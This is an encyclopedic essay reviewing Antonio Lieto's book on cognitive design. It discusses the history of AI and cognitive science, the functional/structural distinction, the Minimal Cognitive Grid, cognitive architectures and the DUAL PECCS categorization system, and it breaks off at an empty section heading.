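# Antonio Lieto's "Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds"

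## What the book argues and the history behind it

*Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds* is an academic book by Antonio Lieto, an Italian computer scientist, about the relation between artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science, the study of thought that draws on psychology, linguistics, philosophy and computer modelling. Routledge published it in April 2021, in six chapters and about 120 pages of text. Lieto was then a researcher at the University of Turin and vice-president of the Italian Association of Cognitive Science. Since October 2023 he has been an associate professor at the University of Salerno. He works largely on knowledge representation, which means writing down what a system knows in a form that a program can reason with, and that interest shows in the systems he examines in the book.

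Lieto argues that researchers in AI and cognitive science worked closely together at first, drifted apart in the mid-1980s, and should collaborate again. He proposes that they do this through what he calls the cognitive design approach, in which they build artificial systems under constraints taken from what is known about human or animal cognition.

Chapter 1 covers the history. In chapter 2, Lieto distinguishes functional design, which copies what a mind does, from structural design, which also constrains how the system does it. Chapter 3 presents the principles of cognitive design and introduces the Minimal Cognitive Grid, his method for ranking artificial systems by how faithfully they model a natural one. Chapter 4 applies the grid to existing systems, chapter 5 compares tests of machine intelligence, including the Turing test, and chapter 6 discusses future research.

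### Two separate benefits

The publisher's summary promises both better AI technology and plausible models of cognition. *From Human to Artificial Cognition and Back* (Lieto and Radicioni, 2016) separates these two benefits more clearly. The first is technological. Some things that people do easily are very hard for machines, commonsense reasoning above all, and engineers might do better on those tasks by borrowing the human method. The second is explanatory. A psychologist with a theory of how people sort animals into kinds can write the theory as a program, run it, and see where its answers differ from people's. Lieto and Radicioni call such programs "computational experiments". Either benefit can come without the other. For example, a faithful model of human forgetting may have no commercial use.

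In *Il Ruolo delle Scienze Cognitive nell’Intelligenza Artificiale del Futuro* (the role of the cognitive sciences in the AI of the future), Lieto and Paglieri list tasks where they see the technological benefit, including analogy and metaphor, learning from one or a few examples, applying what a system learned in one domain to another, understanding stories, and explaining a decision to a human user. They also point to mistakes that no person would make, such as an image classifier changing its answer when someone alters one to five pixels.

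The list dates from about 2019, and parts of it are now out of date. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in a prompt, and they handle stories and explanations well enough for everyday use. The technological case was partly a bet that methods developed without regard to human cognition would stall on such tasks, but on several of them they did not. The explanatory case never depended on that bet, because a machine can do what people do without showing how people do it.

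### From cybernetics to the Society of Mind

Lieto takes his method from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines that took shape in the 1940s. Its researchers built working models of biological processes to test and refine their theories of those processes. According to Lieto and Radicioni, early AI took up this practice. The field got its name at the Dartmouth workshop in the summer of 1956, where the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the term "artificial intelligence". Lieto notes that cognitive science did not yet exist under that name. Manera and Tirassa (2010) date its formal recognition to the founding of the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1977 and the first conference of the Cognitive Science Society in 1979. Lieto's heading for this part of the story, "When Cognitive Science was AI", therefore applies the name in hindsight.

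Lieto's first example is the General Problem Solver (GPS), which Allen Newell, John Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote at the end of the 1950s. They worked from verbal protocols, recordings of people talking aloud while solving a problem, and tried to make the program follow the same steps. When the program's steps differed from the ones people had described, the programmers could see where and revise the program.

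GPS used a method that Newell and Simon called means-ends analysis. The program compares the present situation with the goal, searches its memory for an operator (an available action) that reduces the difference, applies it, and repeats the process. For example, a traveller at home in Turin wants to be in an office in Rome. The largest difference is several hundred kilometres, and the operator for that distance is the train. The traveller must first reach the station, a few kilometres away, and the operator for that smaller difference is the bus. The bus requires a ticket, which the kiosk downstairs sells. The traveller buys the ticket, rides the bus, takes the train, and walks the last few streets in Rome.

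GPS needed an explicit description of the problem, a set of operators, and information on which operators reduce which differences. Given those, the same procedure could work in many domains, which is why it was called "general". Lieto adds that success is not guaranteed. Some problems require first moving away from the goal, and a method that always tries to get closer can get stuck on them.

Lieto calls GPS arguably the first cognitively inspired AI system. The claim is open to dispute because the same three researchers had already written the Logic Theorist, a program that found proofs in elementary logic. Newell and Simon had it working when they arrived at Dartmouth in 1956, while the other participants brought proposals. *Executable Archaeology* (2026), an account of getting the Logic Theorist to run again from its source code, places that program at the very beginning of the fusion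 of AI and cognitive psychology. GPS came first only if "cognitively inspired" is read narrowly, to mean that the programmers worked from records of people thinking. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) lends that reading some support by crediting GPS with an almost perfect match between the program's steps and the human protocol.

About a decade after GPS, Simon's doctoral student Ross Quillian invented semantic networks, a model of human memory in which concepts are nodes in a graph. Activation spreads from "canary" to linked nodes such as "bird" and "yellow", and the program treats the most active nodes as the most relevant. In 1975 Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth organisers, proposed frames, which store what is typical of a situation. Somebody who opens a door in an unfamiliar house expects a room with walls and a ceiling, and a "room" frame holds those expectations until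 the person sees something different. Minsky meant frames as an attack on McCarthy's programme of representing knowledge in formal logic, which he thought too rigid for common sense. He also drew on psychology, particularly Eleanor Rosch's work on typical members of categories.

Lieto's survey of the early period extends to the "society of mind", which Minsky set out in a 1986 book of that name. Minsky proposed that a mind consists of many small processes, which he called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. Intelligence comes from the way the agents connect. In his example of a child stacking blocks, a builder agent sets off other agents that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. GPS relies mainly on one general method instead, but both are theories of the human mind put in terms a programmer could use.

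### Heuristics and the two paradigms

Lieto devotes a section of this history to heuristics. In *What cognitive research can do for AI*, Lieto and Pozzato follow the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in defining them as mental shortcuts that reach a usable choice with minimal time, knowledge and computation. Simon thought such rules of thumb formed the core of human problem solving. Programmers use the word more loosely, for any rule that cuts down a search, whether or not people use it. For example, a chess program relies on heuristics when it scores millions of positions with a formula, which no human player does.

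In *Cognitive heuristics for commonsense reasoning in the next generation of AI systems*, Lieto divides work on common sense into cognitive heuristics and machine-oriented heuristics. The distinction goes back to Minsky, who in 1961 contrasted "non-human techniques" for building intelligent programs with the imitation of human thought. According to Petricca's 2021 review in the *Rivista Internazionale di Filosofia e Psicologia*, Lieto sees this contrast as the crux of the opposition between classical cognitivism, which works with symbols, and connectionism, which works with neural networks.

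That opposition appears to concern what a mind is made of. Cognitivists hold that intelligence consists of storing symbols, which stand for things, and operating on them by rules. Emergentists expect it to arise from many simple units working in parallel, as in an artificial neural network, or from a body acting in its surroundings. *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in General Artificial Intelligence* (Lieto, Bhatt and colleagues, 2017) also describes different goals for the two camps. Cognitivists aim to capture the mechanisms that stay constant across human cognition, while emergentists aim to let abilities develop over a long period, as a child's do. The symbolic approach was mainstream in both early AI and early cognitive modelling.

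Even so, the symbolic and neural approaches do not map neatly onto the human and machine sides. A neural network can model brain tissue or simply sort photographs well, and a symbolic program can follow a human protocol or prove theorems in a way no person would. Lieto and Paglieri say explicitly that the cognitive agenda is compatible with both neural and symbolic modelling.

### Separation and "rebirth"

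Lieto and Radicioni date the break between AI and cognitive science to the mid-1980s. From then on, the two fields split into subfields, each with its own goals, methods and measures of success. A researcher who competes on a performance measure has little reason to ask whether the program works as people do. The focus on performance produced successes, and Lieto and Pozzato mention superhuman results in chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. But they think research on what intelligence is in general suffered. They call the break a divorce, and Chapter 1 of the book is subtitled "Death and rebirth of a collaboration".

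Petricca's summary instead ties the drift to the rise of neural networks. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland helped revive neural networks in the 1980s to model human cognition. The change in how researchers measured success explains more of the drift.

Few would dispute that AI and cognitive psychology were close early on, and Langley et al. (2009) also describe a long history in which they built on each other's ideas. That this collaboration then died is Lieto's interpretation, and the evidence for it is mixed. Facebook AI's *Human and machine intelligence* describes the two fields as starting as sister projects and then developing independently, with "occasional convergences and divergences". Ron Sun, a cognitive scientist whose endorsement appears on the book's Routledge page, agrees that they mostly went separate ways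 but writes that the cross-fertilisation "has never ceased". Mainstream AI did lose interest in psychology, but a smaller community did not, and work on SOAR and ACT-R, the two best-known computer models of the mind as a whole, continued through the period Lieto describes. Newell doubted that paradigms were a useful unit for writing AI's history, and in 1983 he counted only one in the field so far, or at most two. He was writing just before the shift that Lieto describes, so this is a difference over method more than a rebuttal.

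As evidence of the rebirth, Lieto and Radicioni report renewed interest in universities and industry and cite a series of workshops on AI and cognition that Lieto founded in 2013. Suzuki, in *Common Research Issues to Cognitive Science and Artificial Intelligence*, hoped for a "reunion" of the two communities, and Facebook AI's researchers wrote that the time for one had come. These calls are good evidence that people wanted a reunion but weaker evidence that it happened. Bianchini (2023), in the *Book Reviews* of *Argumenta*, offers firmer support by pointing to newer work in AI, such as embodied and biologically inspired systems, whose designers care about biological plausibility.

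### Why human limits matter

Chapter 3 gives a reason for building human limits into a design. Classical models of rational choice assume an agent who weighs every option and picks the one with the highest expected utility, or best average outcome. Simon's theory of bounded rationality, from the 1950s, starts from the fact that people lack the time, information and computing power to do this. Someone looking for a flat, for example, stops when they find one that is good enough instead of inspecting every flat in the city.

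Bounded rationality in this form says that people fall short of the ideal but not which shortcut they should take. Resource-rationality, a later development, puts the cost of thinking into the calculation. Of all the strategies *h* that an agent could run, the resource-rational one maximises

*value(h) = expected utility of the result of h − cost of running h*.

Suppose an exhaustive search yields a result worth 100 but takes time and effort worth 40, while a shortcut yields 85 and takes 5. The search is then worth 60 overall and the shortcut 80, so a rational agent takes the shortcut. The shortcut, which had looked like a human failing, is therefore the best use of limited time and effort. A programmer can also compute this choice, and Petricca describes the chapter as a movement towards models of rationality that an algorithm can process.

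The same calculation counts against part of Lieto's argument. If the agent has a fast computer, so that the deduction is only 1 for the exhaustive search and almost nothing for the shortcut, the search wins by 99 to about 85. *Heuristic Reasoning in AI* (2024) makes a related point with games. A low-capacity system may need heuristics for 100-dimensional chess, while a high-capacity one may play tic-tac-toe using only optimal strategies. Any model meant to explain people should therefore include human limits. Building those limits into technology is justified only where the machine is also short of something, such as data, time or energy, and an engineer would have to show that case by case.

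### Cognitive architectures and the Common Model

Lieto's preferred tool for this work is the cognitive architecture, a notion that Newell introduced in his search for a unified theory of cognition. The term covers both an abstract model of how the parts of a mind, such as memory, learning and decision, work together and the software that implements the model. The architecture stays fixed while the knowledge in it changes, much as one person can learn both chess and cooking. Langley et al. contrast architectures with expert systems, which are skilled in one narrow field. Lieto and colleagues caution that some engineers build "architectures" to meet users' requirements, without regard to whether the result resembles a mind, and that these are conventional software designs, however capable.

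The book's last chapter discusses the move towards a Common Model of Cognition, also called the Standard Model of the Mind. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom developed it from a consensus among participants at a 2013 symposium, by comparing three architectures: Soar, ACT-R and Sigma. The model describes what the three have in common rather than adding a fourth architecture. They share a working memory for the current situation, separate long-term stores for facts and for skills, and modules for perception and movement. The Conversation's *Cross-pollination among neuroscience, psychology and AI research yields a foundational understanding* explains that the modules run in parallel, so that a person can remember something while looking around, and that each does many small computations at once. But the model allows only one deliberate action at a time, roughly every 50 milliseconds.

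The model also identifies areas without consensus, which included emotion, mental imagery and reasoning about one's own thinking when it was proposed. The consensus is among people who already build architectures of this type, and emergentists and developers of large neural networks need not accept it. Lieto himself belongs to the group that shares this consensus. In 2018 he published a paper with Lebiere and others on what the model should require of an agent's higher-level knowledge.

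## Functional and structural design, and how the book tells them apart

The distinction in chapter 2 comes partly from the philosophy of mind. In "Minds and Machines" (1960), Hilary Putnam introduced functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by the role it plays. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that causes wincing, distraction and a wish for it to stop. Two creatures are in the same mental state if their states have the same relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states. What a creature is made of makes no difference, so a machine could in principle be in pain.

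According to Lieto (2022), in *Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid*, AI researchers turned Putnam's account of what mental states are into a way of designing programs. In the most radical version of this functional design, a program explains a human ability if the two have the same inputs and outputs and a broadly similar organisation of parts. Lieto rejects this view, and in the book he says that a functional system is a model of cognition only if its designers also add structural constraints, which tie its internal workings to those of the natural system.

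### Why equal output is not enough

Donvito and Lieto (2026), in *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy*, illustrate the point with an aeroplane and a bird. Both fly, but an airliner gets its thrust from engines and a sparrow gets it from flapping, so taking the airliner apart would teach us nothing about the sparrow's muscles. Donvito and Lieto call the two mechanisms entirely different, which goes a little too far. Both kinds of wing produce lift by pushing air downwards, so understanding one helps an engineer understand the other, and even here the match between machine and animal is a matter of degree.

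In chapter 4 of the book, Lieto finds no cognition in IBM's question-answering system Watson or DeepMind's Go player AlphaGo, despite the talk of "cognitive computing" that surrounded them, according to the summary by Bringsjord, Bello and Oswald in *The Minimal Cognitive Grid+, Universal Cognition and Perceptual Performance*. Donvito and Lieto now say the same of large language models.

These verdicts rest on a logical point that predates the book, which is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Webb (2001), in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, describes a case of this. Researchers built a robot to study how desert ants use landmarks to find their way home. The robot first stored a snapshot of the view from its goal and compared later views with it, and it got back. The researchers then replaced the snapshot with something much simpler, a single average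 of the directions to the landmarks, and the robot showed the same homing behaviour. The researchers therefore could not tell from the robot's success which of the two methods an ant uses.

### The cat and the continuum

Even if matching the output is too little, a designer cannot build a replica that matches everything. Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, and Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, remarked in 1945 that the best model of a cat is another cat, "or preferably the same" one. Donvito and Lieto treat this as a paradox because every added detail requires a finer one, down to microscopic physics.

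Rosenblueth and Wiener were less troubled by it. Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, quotes their surrounding argument that people cannot grasp any substantial part of the universe without abstraction, and that science can understand it only through partial models. So a perfect copy of a cat would be a poor model even if someone could make one, because it would be as hard to understand as the original.

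*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito et al., 2026) quotes a 1979 remark by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. He said that any program that computes the right function will do if modellers put no restrictions on a model, but that they end up reproducing a whole human being if they apply every possible restriction. Lieto and his co-authors conclude that functional and structural design are the two ends of a continuum and that useful models lie between them.

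Neural networks and symbolic programs can both lie anywhere between the functional and structural ends of the range. Donvito and Lieto put today's deep learning networks towards the functional end, partly because they are trained by backpropagation, which sends a network's error backwards to adjust its connections. Francis Crick argued in 1989 that brains are unlikely to learn this way. Spiking networks, whose units send brief pulses as neurons do, lie closer to the structural end. Among symbolic systems, fuzzy logic allows a statement such as "Anna is tall" to be partly true. This makes it more flexible than classical logic, but Donvito and Lieto know of no evidence that people reason by its rules. The General Problem Solver, also a symbolic program, belongs nearer the structural end because its programmers compared its steps with recordings of people thinking aloud.

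### What makes a model plausible

The book defines cognitive plausibility as how accurately an artificial system represents the natural mechanisms it is meant to model. Lieto requires a plausible model to be consistent with current knowledge of the phenomenon and to adequately represent the mechanisms that actually produce the behaviour.

The condition about current knowledge means that an unchanged model can lose its plausibility if psychologists discover something that contradicts it. The condition about actual mechanisms is harder to apply. Researchers often build a model because they don't know the mechanism, so they can only compare the model with the best available theory. Webb notes that "plausible" is often a weaker word than "accurate", since it may mean only that the mechanism could be like the biological one. Lieto's definition requires accuracy, but the evidence will often support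 only the weaker claim.

Lieto also claims that a model's level of abstraction doesn't affect its plausibility. A model of the steps in a person's reasoning can be as plausible as a model of that person's neurons. In his review of the book, Bianchini calls this position somewhat controversial. Some researchers think the right level for modelling the mind is symbolic, while others insist on neurons or the body, and the dispute goes back to the beginnings of both fields. Bianchini nevertheless welcomes Lieto's attempt to get past this dispute, partly because it justifies systems that mix the two approaches.

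Webb, writing about robots two decades earlier, supplies the best reply on Lieto's behalf. She separates a model's accuracy from its level and its amount of detail. A model can be wrong at any level, and one with many neurons may have the wrong connections. In an example she takes from ecology, a model with one variable for "nutrients" can be more realistic than one with separate variables for nitrogen and oxygen, if the more detailed model leaves out all the other nutrients.

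That answers the view that lower-level models are always better, but it doesn't show that every level suits every question. Webb also cites work suggesting that low-level details are unimportant in some forms of neural computation and critical in others, and that only experiments can settle which. If the exact timing of neural pulses produces some behaviour, a model without pulses will miss the mechanism. Lieto's claim holds if it means only that no level should be favoured in advance. His own condition about actual mechanisms rules out a stronger reading.

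### From Webb's seven criteria to the grid

Plausibility in this sense still needs a procedure for judging it. Lieto, in *The Minimal Cognitive Grid*, says that despite an enormous literature on computational explanation, nobody had turned the idea into a practical method. The Minimal Cognitive Grid (MCG) is his attempt, and he built it from seven dimensions that Webb had proposed for describing robot models of animals:

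- biological relevance, or whether the model generates and tests hypotheses about a real animal
- level, meaning the smallest units in the model, such as neurons or whole animals
- generality, the range of biological systems the model can represent
- abstraction, or how much detail the model leaves out
- structural accuracy, or how well the model's mechanisms reflect the real ones
- performance match, or how closely the behaviours agree
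- medium, the physical stuff of the model

Lieto objected that Webb's list left out programs that exist only in a computer, and therefore most cognitive models, because she was interested in robots with bodies. He added that she did not consider constraints from psychology, such as the shortcuts people take when deciding under uncertainty. He also found that relevance and structural accuracy overlap, and that Webb gave no clear way to measure either.

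Lieto's grid has three dimensions. The functional/structural ratio compares the parts of a system that merely do a job with the parts that do it the way a natural mind does, and a lower ratio is better. To work it out, an evaluator has to break the system down into its parts, which also shows which of them could explain something about the mind. Generality is the range of tasks or mental faculties that one system covers. Performance match is how closely the system's results, including its errors and response times, match those of people or animals. An evaluator can judge all three in words or in numbers, and Donvito and Lieto have since written formulas for them.

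Webb meant her seven dimensions as a map and says that no single position on it is the correct one, but Lieto uses his three to rank systems. He also presents generality as Webb's idea, though she was counting the target systems a model applies to, and he counts the abilities within one system. For Webb, a model doesn't have to be general to be relevant. A robot that explains only how a cricket finds its mate could be excellent biology and still do badly on Lieto's generality.

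Merging relevance with accuracy also leaves the grid with no obvious place for a model that answers a real biological question with inaccurate mechanisms. Webb kept the two apart to allow for such models, and she gives mathematical models in evolutionary theory as an example.

### Why errors and response times count

For performance match, Lieto borrows from psychometric AI, an approach associated with Selmer Bringsjord in which researchers test machines with validated test batteries like those psychologists give people. Bringsjord and colleagues describe one such test, in which the subject studies a picture for one minute and then must say from memory whether it contained fewer than seven birds or whether a zebra stood to the right of one.

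Mistakes on such a test reveal more than a high score about how the subject produced its answers, because all perfect scores look the same. Webb describes an example from a study of human drawing. When people draw curves, their hands slow down in the bends according to a regular relation between speed and curvature. The researchers wanted to know whether the nervous system applies this relation as a rule or whether it is a by-product. They programmed a robot arm to move its joints in simple, smooth oscillations, without the rule. The arm still followed the relation for small patterns and deviated from it for larger ones, as the human subjects did. Many designs could have reproduced the relation, but fewer would have deviated from it in the same way, so the shared deviation is the better evidence that the relation is a by-product.

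A model can also be useful when it fails to match the animal. According to one hypothesis, lobsters follow a smell by comparing its strength at their two antennules from moment to moment. Researchers put a robot that worked this way into the lobsters' own flow tank, and its failure to match the lobsters' behavior ruled the hypothesis out.

Response times are harder to compare, because the same program runs faster on a faster computer. Lieto says in a 2022 paper that the comparison should in principle hold the hardware equal, but makes an exception for a model that gets closer to human times because its design makes good use of powerful chips. Lieto would rank it above an equivalent model that cannot use them. This seems a mistake, because suiting a graphics processor doesn't make a program more like a human mind. The pattern of times is more informative than the times themselves. For instance,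 people take longer to decide whether two drawings show the same object when one is rotated further. A model of how they do it should slow down in the same way, whatever computer it runs on.

Lieto accepts that a system could match human errors and times without being structural. Alan Turing showed how in a sample exchange in his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. The respondent, asked to add 34,957 and 70,764, pauses for about thirty seconds and gives an answer that is wrong by a hundred. A programmer can add both the delay and the error on purpose, so the grid also has a dimension for what happens inside the system. Webb later wrote an article contrasting models of real animals with models of invented ones. A commentary on it, *Some virtues of modeling with both hands*, compares judging a model only by its behaviour, when something is already known about the mechanism, to working with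 the good hand tied behind one's back.

### The grid and other tests

Chapter 5 compares the grid with better-known ways of judging machines. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The judge sees only text, so passing the test is no evidence of how the machine works. According to *ACM Computing Reviews*, Lieto argues that the grid is more useful because it is less subjective and depends less on language.

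John Searle's Chinese Room (1980) is a thought experiment rather than a test. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook for answering Chinese messages with other Chinese symbols. The answers convince the people outside, but the person in the room doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His argument helps Lieto to the extent that it separates good output from what goes on inside, but it applies equally to structural models. Searle thought that even a program simulating every neuron of a Chinese speaker would not understand Chinese. Lieto can accept that and still defend his grid, because a simulation can explain how something works without having the property itself, just as a model of a storm can explain rain without producing any.

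The Newell test comes closest to Lieto's purpose. John Anderson and Christian Lebiere proposed it in 2003 to grade theories of the mind on twelve criteria drawn from Newell's work. Most concern what a mind can do, such as learn, use language and act in real time. A few go further, including whether a brain could realise the theory. Anderson and Lebiere tried the test on ACT-R, Anderson's own architecture, and on classical connectionism. Lieto considers the grades subjective.

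The remaining tests have clear scores, so that complaint cannot apply to them. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The machine has to say what "it" refers to, and changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. Hector Levesque designed these questions to require common sense, though language models now answer them about as well as people do. In the challenges run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, driverless cars had to complete a course. Robots play football in RoboCup and do household chores in RoboCup@Home. Unlike chat programs, the machines in these contests have to act in the physical world, but the organisers reward success however a team achieves it.

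The grid adds the functional/structural ratio to all of these, which reintroduces judgement. An evaluator can score a football match without a theory of the mind, but must choose one to compare a component with before calling it structural. Lieto describes the grid as nonsubjective, which is fair only once people agree on the theory.

The grid also gives very different results from measures of general intelligence. Bringsjord and colleagues contrast it with Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal definition, a weighted sum of the reward an agent earns across many environments. An agent could be maximally intelligent by that measure and have almost no cognitive power by an extended version of the grid. The two results are compatible because Legg and Hutter meant to measure success, not resemblance to people.

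### Does function already include mechanism?

A functionalist can fairly reply to Lieto that Putnam defined mental states partly by their relations to one another, so he would not treat two systems as equivalent if they had the same outputs but differently organised inner states. The position Lieto attacks is in places closer to behaviourism, which considers only outward behaviour. Da Pelo and colleagues nearly concede this when they describe the view that only outputs matter as a radical functionalism akin to behaviourism.

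The functionalist can then ask for a more detailed description. "Adds two numbers" is a function. So are "adds the last column", "remembers the carry" and "moves one column to the left", which together make up a mechanism for adding. Webb quotes a general version of this point from James Feibleman, who wrote in 1954 that at any level of organisation, the mechanism lies at the level below and the purpose at the level above. A program that performs all the small functions in the right order has therefore copied the mechanism, at least down to that level.

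One of Lieto's own examples supports the functionalist. Newell and Simon studied a puzzle in which each letter stands for a different digit:

*DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where D = 5*.

The last column gives 5 + 5 = 10, so T is 0 and 1 carries over. In the second column from the left, O plus E gives O again, so E must be 0 or 9. T is already 0, so E is 9. R is the last digit of L + L + 1, so it must be odd, and the first column makes it larger than 5. Since 9 is taken, R is 7. The column A + A = E then makes A equal to 4. Solving the letters in this order avoids having to remember a list of possible values or go back on a guess.

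Newell and Simon's program had a small short-term memory and followed this order, and people follow roughly the same one. Lieto takes this as evidence that human thinking proceeds one step at a time with limited memory. The program contains nothing like a neuron, so it is a functional model of the brain but a structural model of the steps in reasoning. The order alone is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because a computer with unlimited memory would follow much the same order if programmed to fill in the most constrained letter first. Newell and Simon therefore needed the recordings of people thinking aloud, and Lieto also mentions eye movements.

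"Functional" and "structural" describe a system relative to a level, so no system is simply one or the other. The distinction reduces to how far down the levels the correspondence goes and whether anyone has checked it. Da Pelo and colleagues use the helpful term "functional-only" for a component that does the job without the mechanism that a particular theory specifies. A functionalist can accept that term without conceding anything.

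Lieto's conclusion that purely functional systems explain nothing about the natural mechanism also needs qualifying. A functional system can refute a claim about what a task requires. A computer that won by searching millions of positions refuted the belief that championship chess requires human intuition. A functional part can also provide evidence about what a natural part does. In an experiment that Lieto analyses, researchers replaced a nerve pathway in lampreys, which are eel-like fish, with an electromechanical device. They built the device to match their hypothesis about how the pathway turns signals from the brain into movements that keep the animal upright. The lampreys stabilised themselves about as well as intact ones. This result supported the hypothesis about what the pathway does, although, as Lieto says, the device revealed nothing about how the nerve cells do it.

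## Knowledge representation and commonsense reasoning

Lieto examines the cognitive architectures SOAR and ACT-R at what Newell called the knowledge level, which describes a system by its knowledge and goals, regardless of how it encodes them. He objects that the architectures contain too little knowledge, all of one kind. His remedy is DUAL PECCS, a categorization program he built with Daniele Radicioni and Valentina Rho.

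### How SOAR and ACT-R store knowledge

SOAR treats every task as a search through possible situations. The program compares its working memory with a set of if-then rules, which for a kitchen robot might include "if the goal is tea and the kettle is empty, consider filling the kettle". A rule fires whenever its "if" part matches, and several rules can fire at once. It stores facts in a separate long-term memory, as small networks of symbols that it fetches when needed.

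ACT-R also combines if-then rules with a store of facts. Each fact is a "chunk", a short list of attributes and values such as *animal: canary, colour: yellow*. A rule can request a chunk by giving some of its values. ACT-R then returns the matching chunk with the highest activation, a number that rises with recent and frequent use. Researchers can use activation to model forgetting and slow recall, which a plain database does not show.

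This sort of architecture is what *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) calls "task-independent infrastructure", so the facts have to come from elsewhere, and researchers usually type in the few that an experiment needs. In *Some Epistemological Problems with the Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures*, Lieto (2015) complains that the architectures are "general structures without a general content". This is inconvenient for engineers, but Lieto thinks it also weakens the architectures as explanations of the mind. People pick out the one relevant fact from an enormous store. A model with thirty facts in memory doesn't have to do that, so its success is little evidence of how people do it.

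Some researchers have tried to fill the gap. In the Mind's Eye project, which DARPA funded from 2010 to 2012, a team gave ACT-R material from two large lexical databases and an ontology (a formal description of concepts from which a program can deduce consequences). Because the system had to recognise events in video, the team included only material about events. Others connected ACT-R to DBpedia, a machine-readable version of Wikipedia, and to Cyc, an ontology with more than 230,000 concepts.

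Lieto, Lebiere and Oltramari (2017), in *The Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures*, accept that such resources can solve the problem of size. However, they object that an ontology usually records that a tiger is a mammal but not what a typical tiger looks like. They apply this objection even to Cyc, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984 specifically to write down common sense. They also criticize ACT-R, which Lebiere helped to develop.

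### Definitions, prototypes and exemplars

The complaint about kinds of knowledge rests on a dispute in psychology over what a concept is. On the classical view, which goes back to Aristotle, a concept is a definition. For example, something is a triangle if and only if it is a polygon with three sides. This works in mathematics, but few people could give a definition of "chair" or "game" that covers every case.

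In the mid-1970s Eleanor Rosch's experiments persuaded many psychologists that everyday concepts are organised around typical cases. A robin is a better example of a bird than a penguin is. On the prototype view, people store a summary of the typical features and compare new things with it. Something that has fur, barks and wags its tail is close to the prototype of a dog.

The exemplar view replaces the summary with memories of individual cases. Somebody who has seen a penguin and knows it is a bird can recognise the next penguin as a bird by its likeness to the first, although it looks little like a typical bird.

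Psychologists long treated the prototype and exemplar views as rivals. Later experiments suggested that some people use exemplars, a few use prototypes, and many use both. The philosopher Edouard Machery concluded in 2009 that the mind keeps several separate bodies of knowledge about the same category. He thought these had so little in common that psychologists should stop talking about "concepts". Lieto accepts that there are several bodies of knowledge but keeps the concept as a label that they all point to.

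By this standard, SOAR is biased towards definitions. A programmer can list typical features in one of its chunks, but SOAR has no general procedure for cases where typical features conflict with a definition. A whale, for example, has the typical features of a fish but meets the definition of a mammal. ACT-R does better, since it can categorise by prototype or by exemplar. However, the modeller has to choose between them beforehand, whereas people switch without being told to.

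Psychologists have also proposed that concepts resemble small theories. Someone who flips a switch expects light because they have a rough idea of what switches do, and they stop expecting it if they know the bulb is dead. Lieto and his co-authors left this kind of knowledge out of DUAL PECCS at first because they found it too vaguely defined to program. Lieto returned to it in *Heterogeneous Proxytypes Extended* (2019).

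### DUAL PECCS, step by step

The "dual" in DUAL PECCS refers to dual process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind and a slow kind that follows rules. The system finds a candidate category with a fast similarity search, then checks it with slower deduction. *Dual PECCS* (Lieto, Radicioni and Rho, 2016) describes a version that works inside both ACT-R and CLARION, another cognitive architecture.

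The program searches in a conceptual space, an idea from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Each quality of a thing is a dimension, each thing is a point, and similar things lie close together. A concept is a region, and its prototype is the region's centre. The program's prototype of a lion includes three numbers for size, three for colour, the temperature and humidity of the savanna, and a running speed of 40 km/h.

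Within one group of dimensions, such as colour, the distance between two points *p* and *q* is

*d(p, q) = √( Σ wᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² )*,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of dimension *i*. The three colour dimensions run from dark to light, from green to red and from blue to yellow. The lion's beige is (63, 13, 32), and the yellow in a sample description of a tiger is (80, −20, 94). With equal weights, the differences of 17, 33 and 62 give a distance of about 72. Pure white, at (100, 0, 0), is about 98 from the same yellow. On colour alone, then, the description of an ordinary tiger fits a lion better than it fits a white tiger, and the stripes have to correct this.

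One riddle that Lieto and colleagues discuss is "The very big fish that eats plankton". The program first uses a parser to extract the features "fish", "very big" and "eats plankton". It then compares them with its stored exemplars, using only the dimensions that the riddle mentions. If an exemplar is close enough, the program chooses it. Otherwise, it also measures the distance to the prototypes and chooses whichever exemplar or prototype is nearest, preferring the exemplar in a tie. For this riddle, it returns "whale".

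Next the program checks this answer against OpenCyc, the freely available part of Cyc. The answer must be a fish, but OpenCyc classifies whales as mammals, so the program puts "whale" on a list of rejected answers and searches again. The next result is "whale shark", which is a fish and passes. The program outputs both the first guess and the checked answer, which seems sensible because a person who says "fish" loosely may well have meant a whale. If every candidate fails, up to a fixed number of attempts, the program falls back on the category that the ontology alone gives.

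The design answers the complaint about SOAR because it has a procedure for cases where typical features and definitions conflict. It is less clear how closely this follows the human procedure. The program codes movement on a scale from 1 to 8: swim, dig, crawl, walk, run, roll, jump, fly. This makes running as close to rolling as it is to walking, and people are unlikely to see it that way. In the psychological theory, exemplars are remembered individuals, but the program's "exemplars" are often kinds of animal, such as the white tiger. Lieto and his co-authors wrote in 2017 that the advantages of using dual process theory to combine different kinds of reasoning were still not completely clear.

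Size is a problem for this program too. To check an answer, it must match a concept in its conceptual space with the same concept in OpenCyc. The team matched about 13,000 concepts automatically, roughly one in eighteen of those in the ontology, and said the conceptual spaces were still very incomplete.

### The riddles and the human answers

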